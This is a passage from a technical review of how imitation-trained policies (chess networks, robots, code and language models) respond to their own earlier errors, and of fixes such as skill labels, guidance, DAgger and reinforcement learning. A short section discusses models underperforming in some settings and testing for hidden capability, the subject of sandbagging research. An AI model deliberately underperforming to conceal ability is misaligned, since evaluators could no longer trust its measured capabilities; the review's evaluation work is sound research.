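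Most of the effect came from a single direction in the model's activations, shared across questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random one usually left nearly all of it. If the model were inferring a person with particular opinions, the effect should depend on the topic. The activations seem to record mainly whether the earlier answer was yes or no, and much less what it implied about the person answering.

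Simple repetition doesn't explain the results either, because a yes often made the next yes less likely. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the first answer pushed the second in the same direction in only 12% of pairs when the prompt described an opinion survey, but in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The model may still infer something crude about the respondent, such as a tendency to agree. Many of the questions were matters of opinion, and Armstrong switched off thinking mode, so the study can't show whether incompetence on one question carries over to another.

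### Buggy code in the prompt

One of the oldest experiments, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), may be the best parallel to novice lock-in. Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, received prompts with three solved problems followed by a new one. It wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), larger versions of Codex wrote correct code more often after either kind of prompt, but the gap between the two grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to imitation, since buggy code in the training data is probably followed by more buggy code.

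The bugs were in solutions to other problems, so Codex could not have been repeating a wrong answer or building on a faulty line. It may have inferred that the programmer was careless, or it may have learned from the three examples that solutions in this prompt contain bugs.

Later studies often tested something other than whether a model imitates the skill level it sees. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a program whose first lines contained a potential bug. They succeeded 0.5–3.1% of the time, compared with 41–55% when the first lines had no such bug and 3.9–9.3% when they were given no first lines. A model that treats the given lines as correct will usually fail this test, whatever skill level it is imitating. In an example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed code with a mistake the project's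 programmers had once made, using the variable p1 where p2 was needed. The model may have learned such a bug from its training data rather than inferred it from the prompt.

Recent results on security flaws are mixed. *SoK* (2025) tested models on 200 functions and found that those shown a corrected version reproduced flaws no less often than those shown the flawed one. But *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new code can be far less secure when the project's existing code is insecure. Coding agents read many files before they write and adapt to a project's conventions. If every file builds database queries in the same unsafe way, an agent can copy the flaw along with the style. This may explain why insecure code had a clear effect on agents but not in the single-function test.

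### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens after an error.

| Explanation | Later errors | Performance on an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers a weak author | Varied, like those of a person at that level | Worse |
| The model copies a pattern | The same answer or method again | Unchanged |
| The model treats earlier text as correct | Consequences of the earlier error | Unchanged |

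Researchers would therefore learn most by checking whether errors spread to unrelated skills. They could put wrong sums in a model's history and then test its spelling or geography. As in the chess test proposed earlier, the control would be an equally strange history without the errors.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* gives some reason to expect errors in one skill to spread to others. Training a model to answer one set of questions truthfully made it more truthful on other topics, and a probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model wrote it. Experiments with artificial arithmetic data showed that this generalization depends on the structure of the training data. Errors should therefore probably spread only between skills that are correlated in the training data, so bad arithmetic might affect a model's physics more than its spelling.

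Another test is to vary the type of error. If a model is inferring the author's skill, a mistake that only beginners make should lead to more later errors than a slip that experts also make, even if both answers are equally wrong. None of the studies described here made this comparison or tested an unrelated skill after planting errors. To test an unrelated skill in a policy trained on game video, a researcher could plant several badly timed jumps and then check whether the character's aim gets worse.

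## Can the policy be told or steered to act like an expert?

Designers can steer a policy towards expert behaviour, rather than leave it to infer skill from its own moves, by giving it a rating as an input, starting the episode with moves recorded from an expert, asking for a successful outcome, or changing the network's activations directly. Each method can raise the posterior probability that the demonstrator is an expert, but later errors can often lower it again.

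In the running example, experts blunder on 2% of moves and novices on 20%, so each blunder multiplies the odds of "novice" by 10. The table shows how probable "novice" becomes if an exact predictor then blunders several times in a row.

| Control | No blunders yet | 1 blunder | 2 blunders | 3 blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Request for a win | 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
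| 20 clean moves by an expert as a prefix | 2% | 15% | 63% | 95% |
| "Expert" label that is right 99% of the time | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| "Expert" label that is always right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the second row, we assumed that experts win 80% of their games and novices 20%, and that a blunder reduces both groups' chances of winning by the same factor. A label that is right 99% of the time provides as much evidence as about 23 clean moves, and two blunders are enough to cancel it.

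A high rating doesn't guarantee good play in every game, because a strong player may lend the account to a friend or play while half asleep. If the training data includes such games, a network can learn that a high rating followed by three lost pieces usually means more bad moves. The more often a label was misleading in training, the more easily errors override it, and only a label that was always accurate would still hold after any number of errors.

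### A rating as an input

Allie, the chess policy built by Zhang and colleagues, receives both players' ratings before the first move. A separate token for every rating would have two drawbacks. The network would see few games for each one, and it would have no built-in reason to treat 1500 and 1505 as similar. Allie therefore learns just two tokens, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes them. For a rating k, the input is

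e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A 2500-rated player is represented as one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong. Monroe and colleagues use the same method in Maia-3, a family of Chessformer networks that predict human moves, but they set the weak end at 0 and the strong end at 5000, so a 2500-rated player is an even mix. Nobody is rated near 5000. A user could enter 4000, but no recorded game determines how the network should respond to that rating.

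The rating changes a good deal of the network's computation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* switched off each of Maia-3's attention heads in turn to measure how deep in its eight layers the computation for a move takes place. When the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for forks (moves that attack the king and queen at once) increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. It also increased for blunders, even though the network became less likely to play them.

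Zhang and colleagues tested whether Allie plays at the level it is given by having it play people on Lichess, with its rating set to match each opponent's. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500.

The shortfall at the top probably comes mostly from a lack of calculation. When Zhang and colleagues added a search of about 50 continuations per move, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 against the same class of opponent. A label can select expert behaviour only if the network can produce it, and one pass through a network may not find the moves a grandmaster finds by looking ahead.

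Still, Allie's own mistakes may also have made it play below the rating it was given, because its input includes all the earlier moves in the game. Search would hide this effect by preventing many of the mistakes. Players complained about blunders late in the game, as expected if mistakes gradually outweighed the rating. But they would probably also notice late blunders if the policy had memorised its openings and was just weaker afterwards.

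A direct test would give a policy a high rating and a history of terrible moves, then measure how well it plays. No study covered here does this. Zhang and colleagues came close by building a set of games made of random legal moves. They used it to check whether Allie had learned the rules, and its preferred move was legal in 99.9% of these positions. They didn't report how good the moves were or whether a higher rating improved them.

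Allie is the best candidate for this test. Maia-2 receives no move history, so past errors can affect its predictions only through the current position. Maia-3 receives only three earlier moves by the player about to move.

A tester could also calculate in advance how strongly a history contradicts its label. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page about networks for the board game Go, describes a network that predicts moves for a chosen rank and suggests using it to estimate a player's rank. Such a network gives the probability of the same moves at every rank. If a game is a thousand times more probable for a beginner than for an expert, an "expert" label has to outweigh that much evidence.

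### Quality labels for robots

Robot data rarely comes with ratings, but researchers can score the recordings afterwards. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations from operators of varying skill. For one simulated task, they sorted the successful demonstrations into four equal groups by speed and gave the policy the group number as an input. The robot took an average of 194 steps (about 10 seconds) when they asked for the fastest group and 308 steps (about 15 seconds) when they asked for the slowest.

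A label mainly selects from behaviour the policy has already learned. Kang and colleagues ran a policy 1,800 times with the label for the smoothest movement, and none of its successful attempts was as smooth as the median attempt of a policy they had repeatedly retrained on its own successes. A very narrow label also risks more failures. As they divided the demonstrations into more groups, up to 32, the robot became slightly faster but succeeded less often, presumably because fewer demonstrations carried the top label.

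Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, applied the idea to a general-purpose robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. Its text prompt contains three labels:

- the length of the episode, as a measure of speed
- a quality score from 1 to 5, assigned by people
- whether the robot makes a mistake in the current segment

When the robot is operating, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistake, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded episodes exceed.

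These labels make weak demonstrations more useful. Ai and colleagues trained policies to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human data. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse data, but without them it could get worse. This fits the mixture formula, since adding poor demonstrations gives poor folders more weight in an unlabelled policy. A labelled policy can learn about cloth from those demonstrations and still imitate the best folders.

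One alternative is to discard the weak demonstrations, but then the policy can't learn about the task from them. Kang and colleagues found that policies trained only on the best 10% of successful runs tended to produce higher-quality behaviour but succeed less often.

The mistake label may also protect a policy against its own errors in a way that a quality score doesn't. A quality score describes a whole episode, so a serious error is evidence against a high score, whereas the mistake label describes only one segment. If a robot drops a shirt and then picks it up properly, the second segment is labelled "no mistake". The training data therefore include examples of good behaviour after bad, and the same label can be used in the prompt to request it. Ai and colleagues compared policies with all the labels to policies with none, so their results don't show how much the mistake label contributes.

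### Amplifying a label

Ai and colleagues also strengthen the labels while the robot is working, with a method called classifier-free guidance. They had left all three labels out of 15% of the training examples, so the network can predict an action with or without them. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided probability of a ∝ π(a | h, label) × (π(a | h, label) / π(a | h))^β

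By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the factor by which the action a raises the probability of the label. β sets the strength of the guidance, and Ai and colleagues used values from 1.3 to 2.2. Their policy builds each movement by gradually removing noise and applies guidance at every step, so the formula is an approximation for their robot.

Suppose the chess policy in the running example has an "expert" label that is always correct, and β is 1.3. It blunders on about 0.2% of first moves, a tenth of the expert's rate. After an opening blunder, the rate falls to 0.09%. The blunder moves the unlabelled prediction towards the novice's, and guidance pushes the policy away from the unlabelled prediction, so the correction is stronger after an early error.

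Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes experts from other people, whether or not it makes them good. If experts at a video game tend to jump while running more than other players do, a guided policy will jump even more than the experts. Strong guidance can also produce actions that no demonstrator would take, which makes the network's later predictions less reliable.

### An expert's opening as a prefix

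A policy trained on unlabelled video has no skill rating for the user to set. Instead, the user can have an expert play the first part of an episode and then let the policy take over. The expert's moves are in the policy's history, so they raise the weight on the player being an expert, as a recorded player's good moves would.

The policy can correctly treat these moves as evidence, because an expert chose them. The moves are also evidence about facts hidden from the policy. If the expert has a map and takes the left path at a fork, the left path is probably safe. The self-delusion described earlier can begin only when the policy starts choosing moves itself.

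Some moves are much better evidence of a player's skill than others. Ten memorised moves from a popular chess opening may reveal little, but two moves that experts find five times as often as novices multiply the odds that the player is an expert by 25, which is about what 16 ordinary error-free moves would do.

The effect of a prefix is also temporary. P2P receives only the last ten seconds, so ten seconds after the handover its input contains nothing that the expert did. After that, the expert's play affects P2P only through the state of the game, such as a good inventory or a safe position. Pasting in expert play from another episode wouldn't help, because the old frames wouldn't match the current screen.

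The effect of a prefix is hard to measure because a policy that takes over from an expert usually starts from a better position, and may do well for that reason alone. The chess test proposed earlier, in which two histories lead to the same position, would separate the effect of the prefix from that of the position if an expert played one history and a weaker player the other.

The closest evidence comes from the Codex experiment in the previous section, where the model wrote better code after three correct solutions than after three with subtle bugs. Those solutions were to other problems, so they couldn't have improved the model's starting point on the new one. But the experiment doesn't show how many bugs the model would have to write itself before the good examples stopped helping.

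### Asking for a win

If the recordings include results, a designer can put the result at the start of each episode during training and always enter "win" when the policy plays. The posterior over demonstrators becomes

p(z | h, win) ∝ p(z | h) × P(win | z, h)

Asking the policy for a win favours people who usually win and, among the actions those people take, the ones that tend to come before a win. Douglas and colleagues tested such a request in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½.

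| Model's turn | No request | Asked to win |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Moves second | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The request helped a lot, especially when the model moved second. But a perfect player would score close to 1 against random moves, so the model still played far from perfectly.

The game with diamonds and hearts, described earlier, shows one reason why such a request can fail. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A demonstrator who picks at random starts with a diamond and wins with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and starts with a heart and wins with probability ½ × ½ = 1/4. Bayes' rule gives the first card of a policy that is asked to win:

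P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

P(heart first | win) = (1/4) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 2/3

These odds are correct for the demonstrators but wrong for the policy, which always follows a first diamond with two more and wins. The policy chooses its first card as if an average player would choose the rest.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. A larger network or more games by the same random players wouldn't remove it, because the network already predicts those players perfectly.

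The problem is worse for longer plans. If the winning sequence were ten diamonds instead of three, only 1 winner in 257 would have started with a diamond, so the policy would almost never start with one. Having enough experts in the data helps. In the three-card game, if more than one demonstrator in nine always played three diamonds, most winners would start with a diamond, and the policy usually would too. With ten cards, more than about 20% of demonstrators would have to be experts.

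Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much the request changes the policy's probabilities, summed over all states. In the card game, the request changes the first choice by only 0.08 bits, but it changes the second and third choices after a diamond by one bit each. The measure is therefore largest where the request helps, while the policy loses games because of its first choice, which hardly changes. A high value is a sign that the policy's later play differs from the demonstrators', but it doesn't show which decision loses games.

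A rating can avoid this failure because it also applies to the later moves. If experts always play three diamonds, a policy with an "expert" label that is never wrong does the same. But the policy may then make the opposite error. If it is set to 2500, it may start a sharp attack because 2500-rated players can finish it, even if the policy itself can't calculate well enough to do so. Allie's weak results against strong players would be consistent with this, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

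Errors can override a request for a win in two ways. A blunder is evidence that the player is a novice, as the table at the start of the section shows, and it also makes wins rare. A policy asked to win from a lost chess position imitates the few people who won from there, many of whom won because their opponent blundered, so it may set traps when it should defend. In the card game, a diamond followed by a heart never wins, so no recorded game matches both the history and the request, and training doesn't determine what the policy does next.

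### Steering and the ability that remains

Steering changes the network's activations while it plays. If the added vector represents an estimate of skill, its effect resembles adding a fixed number to the log odds of "expert" at every move. This effect doesn't fade as a prefix's does, but each new error adds evidence against "expert". Karvonen's skill vector raised his larger model's score after 20 random moves to only 43.2%, compared with 72.3% from the normal start, so the random moves may have partly overridden the vector.

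Steering can work only if the network keeps its ability even when it plays badly. *Playing Dumb*, the study of Maia-2 described earlier, gives the most detailed evidence that it does. Maia-2 has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. They then varied the rating while keeping the board and the weights fixed.

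Their probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating. A probe trained at one rating was also accurate at the others, so the network stores this information in much the same form whether it plays like a novice or a strong player.

The two methods used to recover the better moves were strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept and retraining only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters.

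| Change to the network | Best move found at ratings below 1200 | Blunders | Moves that ignore the relevant concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 52.5% | 93.7% |
| Strengthening random features | 16.3% | 47.3% | 83.8% |
| Strengthening relevant features | 42.7% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Retraining the final layer | 82.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

The last two columns cover every setting at which the unaltered network had not yet settled on the best move. A move counts as ignoring a threatened piece, for example, if it neither moves nor defends that piece.

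The retrained layer didn't need to learn corrections for low-rated play, since it did almost as well (80.0%) when trained only on activations from the highest setting. Maia-2's original final layer is the same at every rating and doesn't receive the rating as a separate input. Its input activations must therefore already contain the difference between weak and strong play, along with the information needed for the better move. The new layer uses that information and is mostly unaffected by the difference.

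The researchers steered Maia-2 one concept at a time, so their results don't show that a single change would make it play like an expert in general. They trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts and tested it on positions where that concept mattered. On positions that depended on other concepts, these layers generally did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings. Steering also required someone to know which concept was relevant, and being told that a knight is in danger, for example, already gives a player much of the answer.

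The choice of positions also limits the result. Maia-2 finds the best move in all of them when set to a high rating, so the study doesn't cover moves that it can't find at any setting. The 172 concepts also concern only the present board. The researchers leave plans over several moves for later work, but a novice may differ from an expert more in planning than in noticing threats.

Maia-2 receives the rating as an input and has no move history. Whether a policy that infers a low rating from its own blunders still retains information about threats is untested. It seems likely, since such a policy must detect threats to predict strong players' moves, and changing its estimate of skill needn't erase that information. But the policy has to compute its estimate during the same pass through the network, and may use it differently from how Maia-2 uses the rating it is given. Researchers could train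 the same probes on Allie or on Karvonen's models, and compare the results after good and bad histories that lead to the same board.

### Weak play as evidence of ability

Testing a policy at only one setting can underestimate its skill. Allie performed at 1134 against opponents rated around 1100 when Zhang and colleagues set it to the opponents' level and let it sample its moves. The same network performed at 1799 against similar opponents when they set it to 2500 and had it play its most likely move. Part of the difference comes from the change in sampling, but a tester who saw only the first result would have underestimated the network by more than 600 points.

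A policy that plays weakly in one context may therefore play better in another. *Playing Dumb* recommends testing a model under different instructions, roles and prompts, and checking whether a small change to the network brings out stronger performance. The best result is a lower limit on the model's ability, since an untested setting could produce a better one. The study adds that its results don't show that language models work the same way, or that a model that gives weak answers is deliberately hiding its abilities.

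If a policy fails under every rating, prefix and request a tester can think of, and still fails after retraining on good examples, inability becomes the more likely explanation. Allie's playing strength of 2136 against strong players is a case of this kind. The rating it was given was already high, and its performance improved only with search.

A robot that works well with "quality 5" in its prompt and no mistakes in its history may do much worse after it has dropped something. Testers who care about reliability should therefore include episodes that start with mistakes already in the history, with the label left at its highest setting.

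VPT's low score in Minecraft, 0.19 crafting tables an hour, remains ambiguous for the same reason. Nobody labelled its videos by skill, so a tester can't condition it on a higher rating. But a tester could have a strong player and a beginner each play the first few minutes of a game, give both characters the same items and surroundings at the handover, and count the tables VPT makes afterwards. If it made more after the strong player's opening, its usual score would reflect whom it was imitating as well as what it can do.

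## Does training the policy on its own behaviour remove the problem?

A policy trained only on recordings learns what people did after their own mistakes. In the running example, where experts blunder on 2% of moves and novices on 20%, recorded players who opened with a blunder blundered again 18% of the time. On-policy training adds histories the policy itself produced and pairs each one with an expert's next move. A blunder in such a history may come from a slip or an unlucky draw, and it is still paired with an expert's move, so it no longer predicts another blunder.

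The change is gradual if the old recordings stay in the training set. In 1,000 recorded games, 110 players open with a blunder and about 20 of them blunder again. Suppose the policy then plays 1,000 games, also opens with a blunder in 110, and an expert names the next move after each of those blunders. About 2 of the expert's 110 moves will be blunders. The combined data contain 220 opening blunders, 22 of them followed by a second, so a network trained on both sets lowers its estimate of a second blunder from 18% to 10%. If the expert corrects the first moves too, the estimate is about 5% after ten such rounds, still above the 2.8% that the network predicts for a first move. Progress slows because a better policy produces fewer blunders for the expert to correct. Training on the expert's moves alone would bring both estimates down to 2%.

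The result depends on who does the correcting. If a randomly chosen player from the recordings corrected each game, the policy's blunders would reveal nothing about that player, and the network would learn to blunder on 11% of moves, the average rate, after any history. This would end the feedback loop, but the policy would no longer behave like one person.

### Expert correction

The standard method is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert plays first and the network learns to copy. In each later round the network plays, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the network reached, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that the weak early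 networks don't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A human expert corrected the steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, and a near-optimal planning program corrected the play in Super Mario Bros. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games.

Their analysis shows how much correction can help. Suppose a network trained on recordings picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches. Over T steps, its mistakes can add as much as T²ε to its total penalty, because one wrong action can lead to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong. With DAgger, the limit is about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the network itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately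 afterwards. With ε at 0.1% in both cases, T at 100 and u at 2, the limit falls from 10 to 0.2 plus the constant.

The gain therefore depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. A driver who brushes a wall loses a second, so u is small. A chess player who loses the queen may lose the game no matter who takes over, so u can be as large as T. In that case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

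This argument is about unfamiliar situations and applies even to a memoryless policy. Swamy and colleagues extended it to policies that use history and imitate an expert who knows a hidden fact. Over a long episode, a corrected policy's average shortfall depends on the error rate it eventually reaches, so early mistakes don't necessarily cause a lasting shortfall. For a policy trained only on recordings, the limit on the shortfall adds up all the errors, including the early ones. The guarantee for corrected policies holds only if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes.

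### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues designed a similar procedure to prevent self-delusion. At each step:

1. The network gives a probability to each action and draws one.
2. The drawn action goes into the history, and the game responds to it.
3. An expert who knows the hidden fact states what they would have done.
4. Training raises the probability that the network gave to the expert's action, and the expert's action is then discarded.

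They call this counterfactual teaching, because the network learns from an action that nobody took. It receives no penalty for the action it drew.

When the network picks box 1 in the two-box game, the expert names box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half, so the network learns that its own choice gives no information about where the prize is. With the five slot machines, after the network pulls an arm and gets no reward, the expert names that same arm 14% of the time, which is the figure derived earlier for an agent that intervenes. Ortega and colleagues prove that a fully trained network of this kind treats all its past actions as interventions and all its observations as evidence.

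In practice the procedure is close to DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it has a different purpose. DAgger makes up for a network's poor predictions in situations it hasn't seen, so its advantage shrinks as the predictions become exact. Self-delusion persists even with exact predictions, so counterfactual teaching remains necessary.

### Why found video isn't enough

Both methods require knowing what the expert would have done next if the policy's action had replaced the expert's own. Recordings can't show this, and the people in online gaming videos aren't available to ask. As described earlier, even a complete set of recordings wouldn't help when the demonstrators acted on hidden facts.

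A developer can look for a substitute expert. In chess, an engine can name a good move in any position. For most video games, the developer would have to hire strong players, as OpenAI hired contractors for VPT, to correct the policy's play. A substitute also has to know the hidden facts. A hired player without the map can't teach the policy which side of the fork is safe, but can teach it how a good player searches without a map.

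Access to the game helps even without an expert. Swamy and colleagues prove a guarantee for methods in which the learner plays the game and is trained to bring its overall play closer to the recorded play. But if novices made half the recordings, the learner is also trained to match the novices.

Training the policy on all the games it plays doesn't remove novice lock-in either. An exact predictor produces games with the same statistics as the recordings, so after an opening blunder it would learn to expect another blunder 18% of the time, as before. If the agent also slips, each round of training would add those slips to what the network imitates. Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that training a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. New information has to come from an expert, from the game's responses or from a score.

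### Retraining on real outcomes

Douglas and colleagues tested the effect of training on a game's responses in the padlock game, where the recorded experts know five switch settings that the policy can only guess. The policy played, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure depending on whether the lock opened, then retrained the policy on the results. This requires no access to the hidden settings, as long as the game draws new ones for each attempt.

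The measure of delusion was how far the network's predicted probability that the lock would open was from the true probability. Retraining reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The two results are compatible, because knowing that a guess may be wrong doesn't reveal the right setting. A policy that flips each of the five unknown switches once passes through 6 of their 32 combinations, which opens about 19% of locks. Both versions opened slightly fewer than that, so the retrained policy probably didn't keep searching after its first attempt failed. Douglas and colleagues expect a retrained network to try more combinations when asked to open the lock, but these scores show little sign of it. The original recordings were still useful, since a network trained on random play alone opened only 0.05% of locks.

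Performance improved more clearly in their noughts-and-crosses experiment. In each of two rounds, they retrained the model on 10,000 games that it had played against random opponents, moving first, when asked to win. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Model's turn and request | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first, asked to win | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
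| Moves second, asked to win | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Moves first, no request | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Moves second, no request | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Without a request, the model improved only when it moved first, which was the situation it had trained on.

Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining can reach perfect play. In each round, the new policy imitates only the successful games of the previous one, and the policies converge to one that succeeds as often as possible. The proof assumes:

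- a game with a fixed length and a finite number of states and actions
- a reward of yes or no that depends only on the final state and action
- a first policy that gives every action some probability in every state
- exact predictions in every round

In the game with diamonds and hearts, for example, the policy starts with a diamond only a third of the time after one round, but it now wins every game it starts that way, while it still wins half the games it starts with a heart. Each further round therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

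| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrators | 50% | 38% |
| After round 1 | 33% | 67% |
| After round 2 | 50% | 75% |
| After round 3 | 67% | 83% |
| After round 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The condition on the first policy is hard to meet in practice. If no demonstrator makes a certain recovering move, the network may give it a probability so close to zero that it never appears in the policy's games, so retraining can't reinforce it. The theorem also guarantees only the final result. In noughts and crosses, predictor-policy incoherence when moving first was slightly higher after two rounds (4.63) than before retraining (4.48), even though the score had risen.

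The theorem covers policies that see only the current state, but we can apply it to a history-conditioned policy by treating each history as a separate state. In games won despite an early blunder, the later moves are mostly good, so the policy learns to play well after a blunder. But few games are won after a bad blunder, so the policy has few examples of recovering from one. A retrained policy may also get little practice at recovering because it seldom blunders.

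### Planted errors

An approach that takes fewer resources is to put artificial mistakes into the training data and follow each one with a correction. Wu and colleagues tried this on three small language models that solved four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced between one and four correct steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

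This worked on planted errors but mostly failed on real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of itself trained without planted errors. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error. Final accuracy rose by less than 5% on multiplication, and on Sudoku it rose by about 10% for two of the models and not at all for the third.

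Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the planted errors and the models' own. The mismatch was probably in where the errors occurred, because the wrong steps themselves were much the same. Their error generator could reproduce between 95% and 99% of the real multiplication errors exactly. A random error usually lands on a step that the model would have got right, so it looks out of place. The model's own errors occur at steps where it favours the wrong answer, and it may favour that answer again when it checks.

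This suggests that adding random blunders to recorded games may not cure novice lock-in. But planted errors can work when real errors are simple and similar. Wu and colleagues cite a self-driving system that drifted towards the edge of its lane until its developers shifted the camera position at random during training and taught it to steer back.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning recovered much better from errors planted in its solutions. They let each model begin a solution, had another model alter a number or an operation, and let the first model finish. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 95% to 42% for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning. This is weak support for the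 view that models learn to correct themselves by practising on their own errors, because R1 was also by far the largest model tested and, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored better than expected. A policy that starts from imitation doesn't have to discover the basics by chance. If the policy blunders and then finds a good move, training rewards the good move, whether or not the people who made such blunders usually found it.

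*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied this to robots at Physical Intelligence. The policy first learned from demonstrations. The robot then attempted tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, while people recorded whether it succeeded and sometimes took over to correct it. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers labelled an action "Advantage: positive" if it improved on this prediction by enough, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. They trained the policy on all the data with these labels, and gave it the positive label when they ran it on the robot.

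As with the mistake label described earlier, a good action can get the best label even in an attempt that started badly.

On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A separate test started with a shirt arranged so that the imitation policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

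Amin and colleagues didn't rely on corrections alone, because taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, and even skilled operators correct it inconsistently and can do little to improve qualities such as speed. These operators fall short of the teacher that DAgger's theory assumes.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured recovery directly in *RePO-VLA*, although they used labelled imitation and not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They disturbed two-armed robots in the middle of a task, for example by shifting an object, and counted how often the robots still finished. Their method raised the average success rate from 20% to 75%. Unlike the data in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, their training data included failures that trained policies had produced themselves, each followed by a correction from a planning program. It also included planted errors.

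*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) combines the two approaches to train a robot's planning model. The model first imitates recoveries, then practises in a simulator that scores every turn on whether the action worked and whether it improved the situation.

The studies by Amin and Liufu show that practice can teach a robot to get out of a bad situation. Their policies act on the present observation and don't receive a long history, so the studies can't show whether practice stops a policy from inferring a weak demonstrator from its own past errors. A researcher could test this by training one of Karvonen's chess models with reinforcement learning from ordinary games and then measuring how much of its strength it keeps after 20 random moves.

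### Changing the data instead

When practice is too expensive or dangerous, a designer can try to reduce the influence of weak demonstrators on the recordings. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, presented a method called ILEED, which estimates each person's skill without skill labels. It models the actions of person i in state s as a mixture of good play and random choice:

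π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / n

Here π* is the policy the method is meant to recover, n is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i(s) is person i's estimated expertise in state s, between 0 and 1. One person can therefore be skilled at driving and poor at aiming. Training estimates π* and everyone's expertise together, and the agent then follows π*. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings included robot recordings and chess endgames.

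The method needs to know who made each recording, which the channel name often roughly indicates for online video. A more serious weakness is that it assumes unskilled people err at random. At the ledge in the first section, 70% of players are novices who jump too early 80% of the time, and the rest are experts who do so 10% of the time. If a player can only jump early or on time, random choice would give 50% early jumps, so the formula can't describe the novices as unskilled experts. On data from such ledges alone, the formula fits better when it treats the novices as the experts, with a loss of 0.81 bits per jump, than when it identifies the experts correctly, with a loss of 0.84.

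*ALIGN* (2026) is a more recent method related to ILEED. It predicts a quality category for each recorded action and gives the policy that category as a label, much as Amin and colleagues do. This doesn't require knowing who made the recording.

Another option is to hide part of the history during training. Liufu and colleagues cut each recording of a recovery where the correction begins and treat the rest as a new episode. They argue that the policy might otherwise learn to treat the mistake as a cue for the correction. In a second stage, they train on the uncut recordings, giving the mistake the lowest value label and the correction the highest.

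A designer could also hide past actions at random during training, so that the network learns to predict without them, and then hide the policy's own actions during play. But the screen or board would still show some earlier mistakes, and without a skill label the policy would play like an average demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues argue that no method without interaction can offer strong guarantees against latching.

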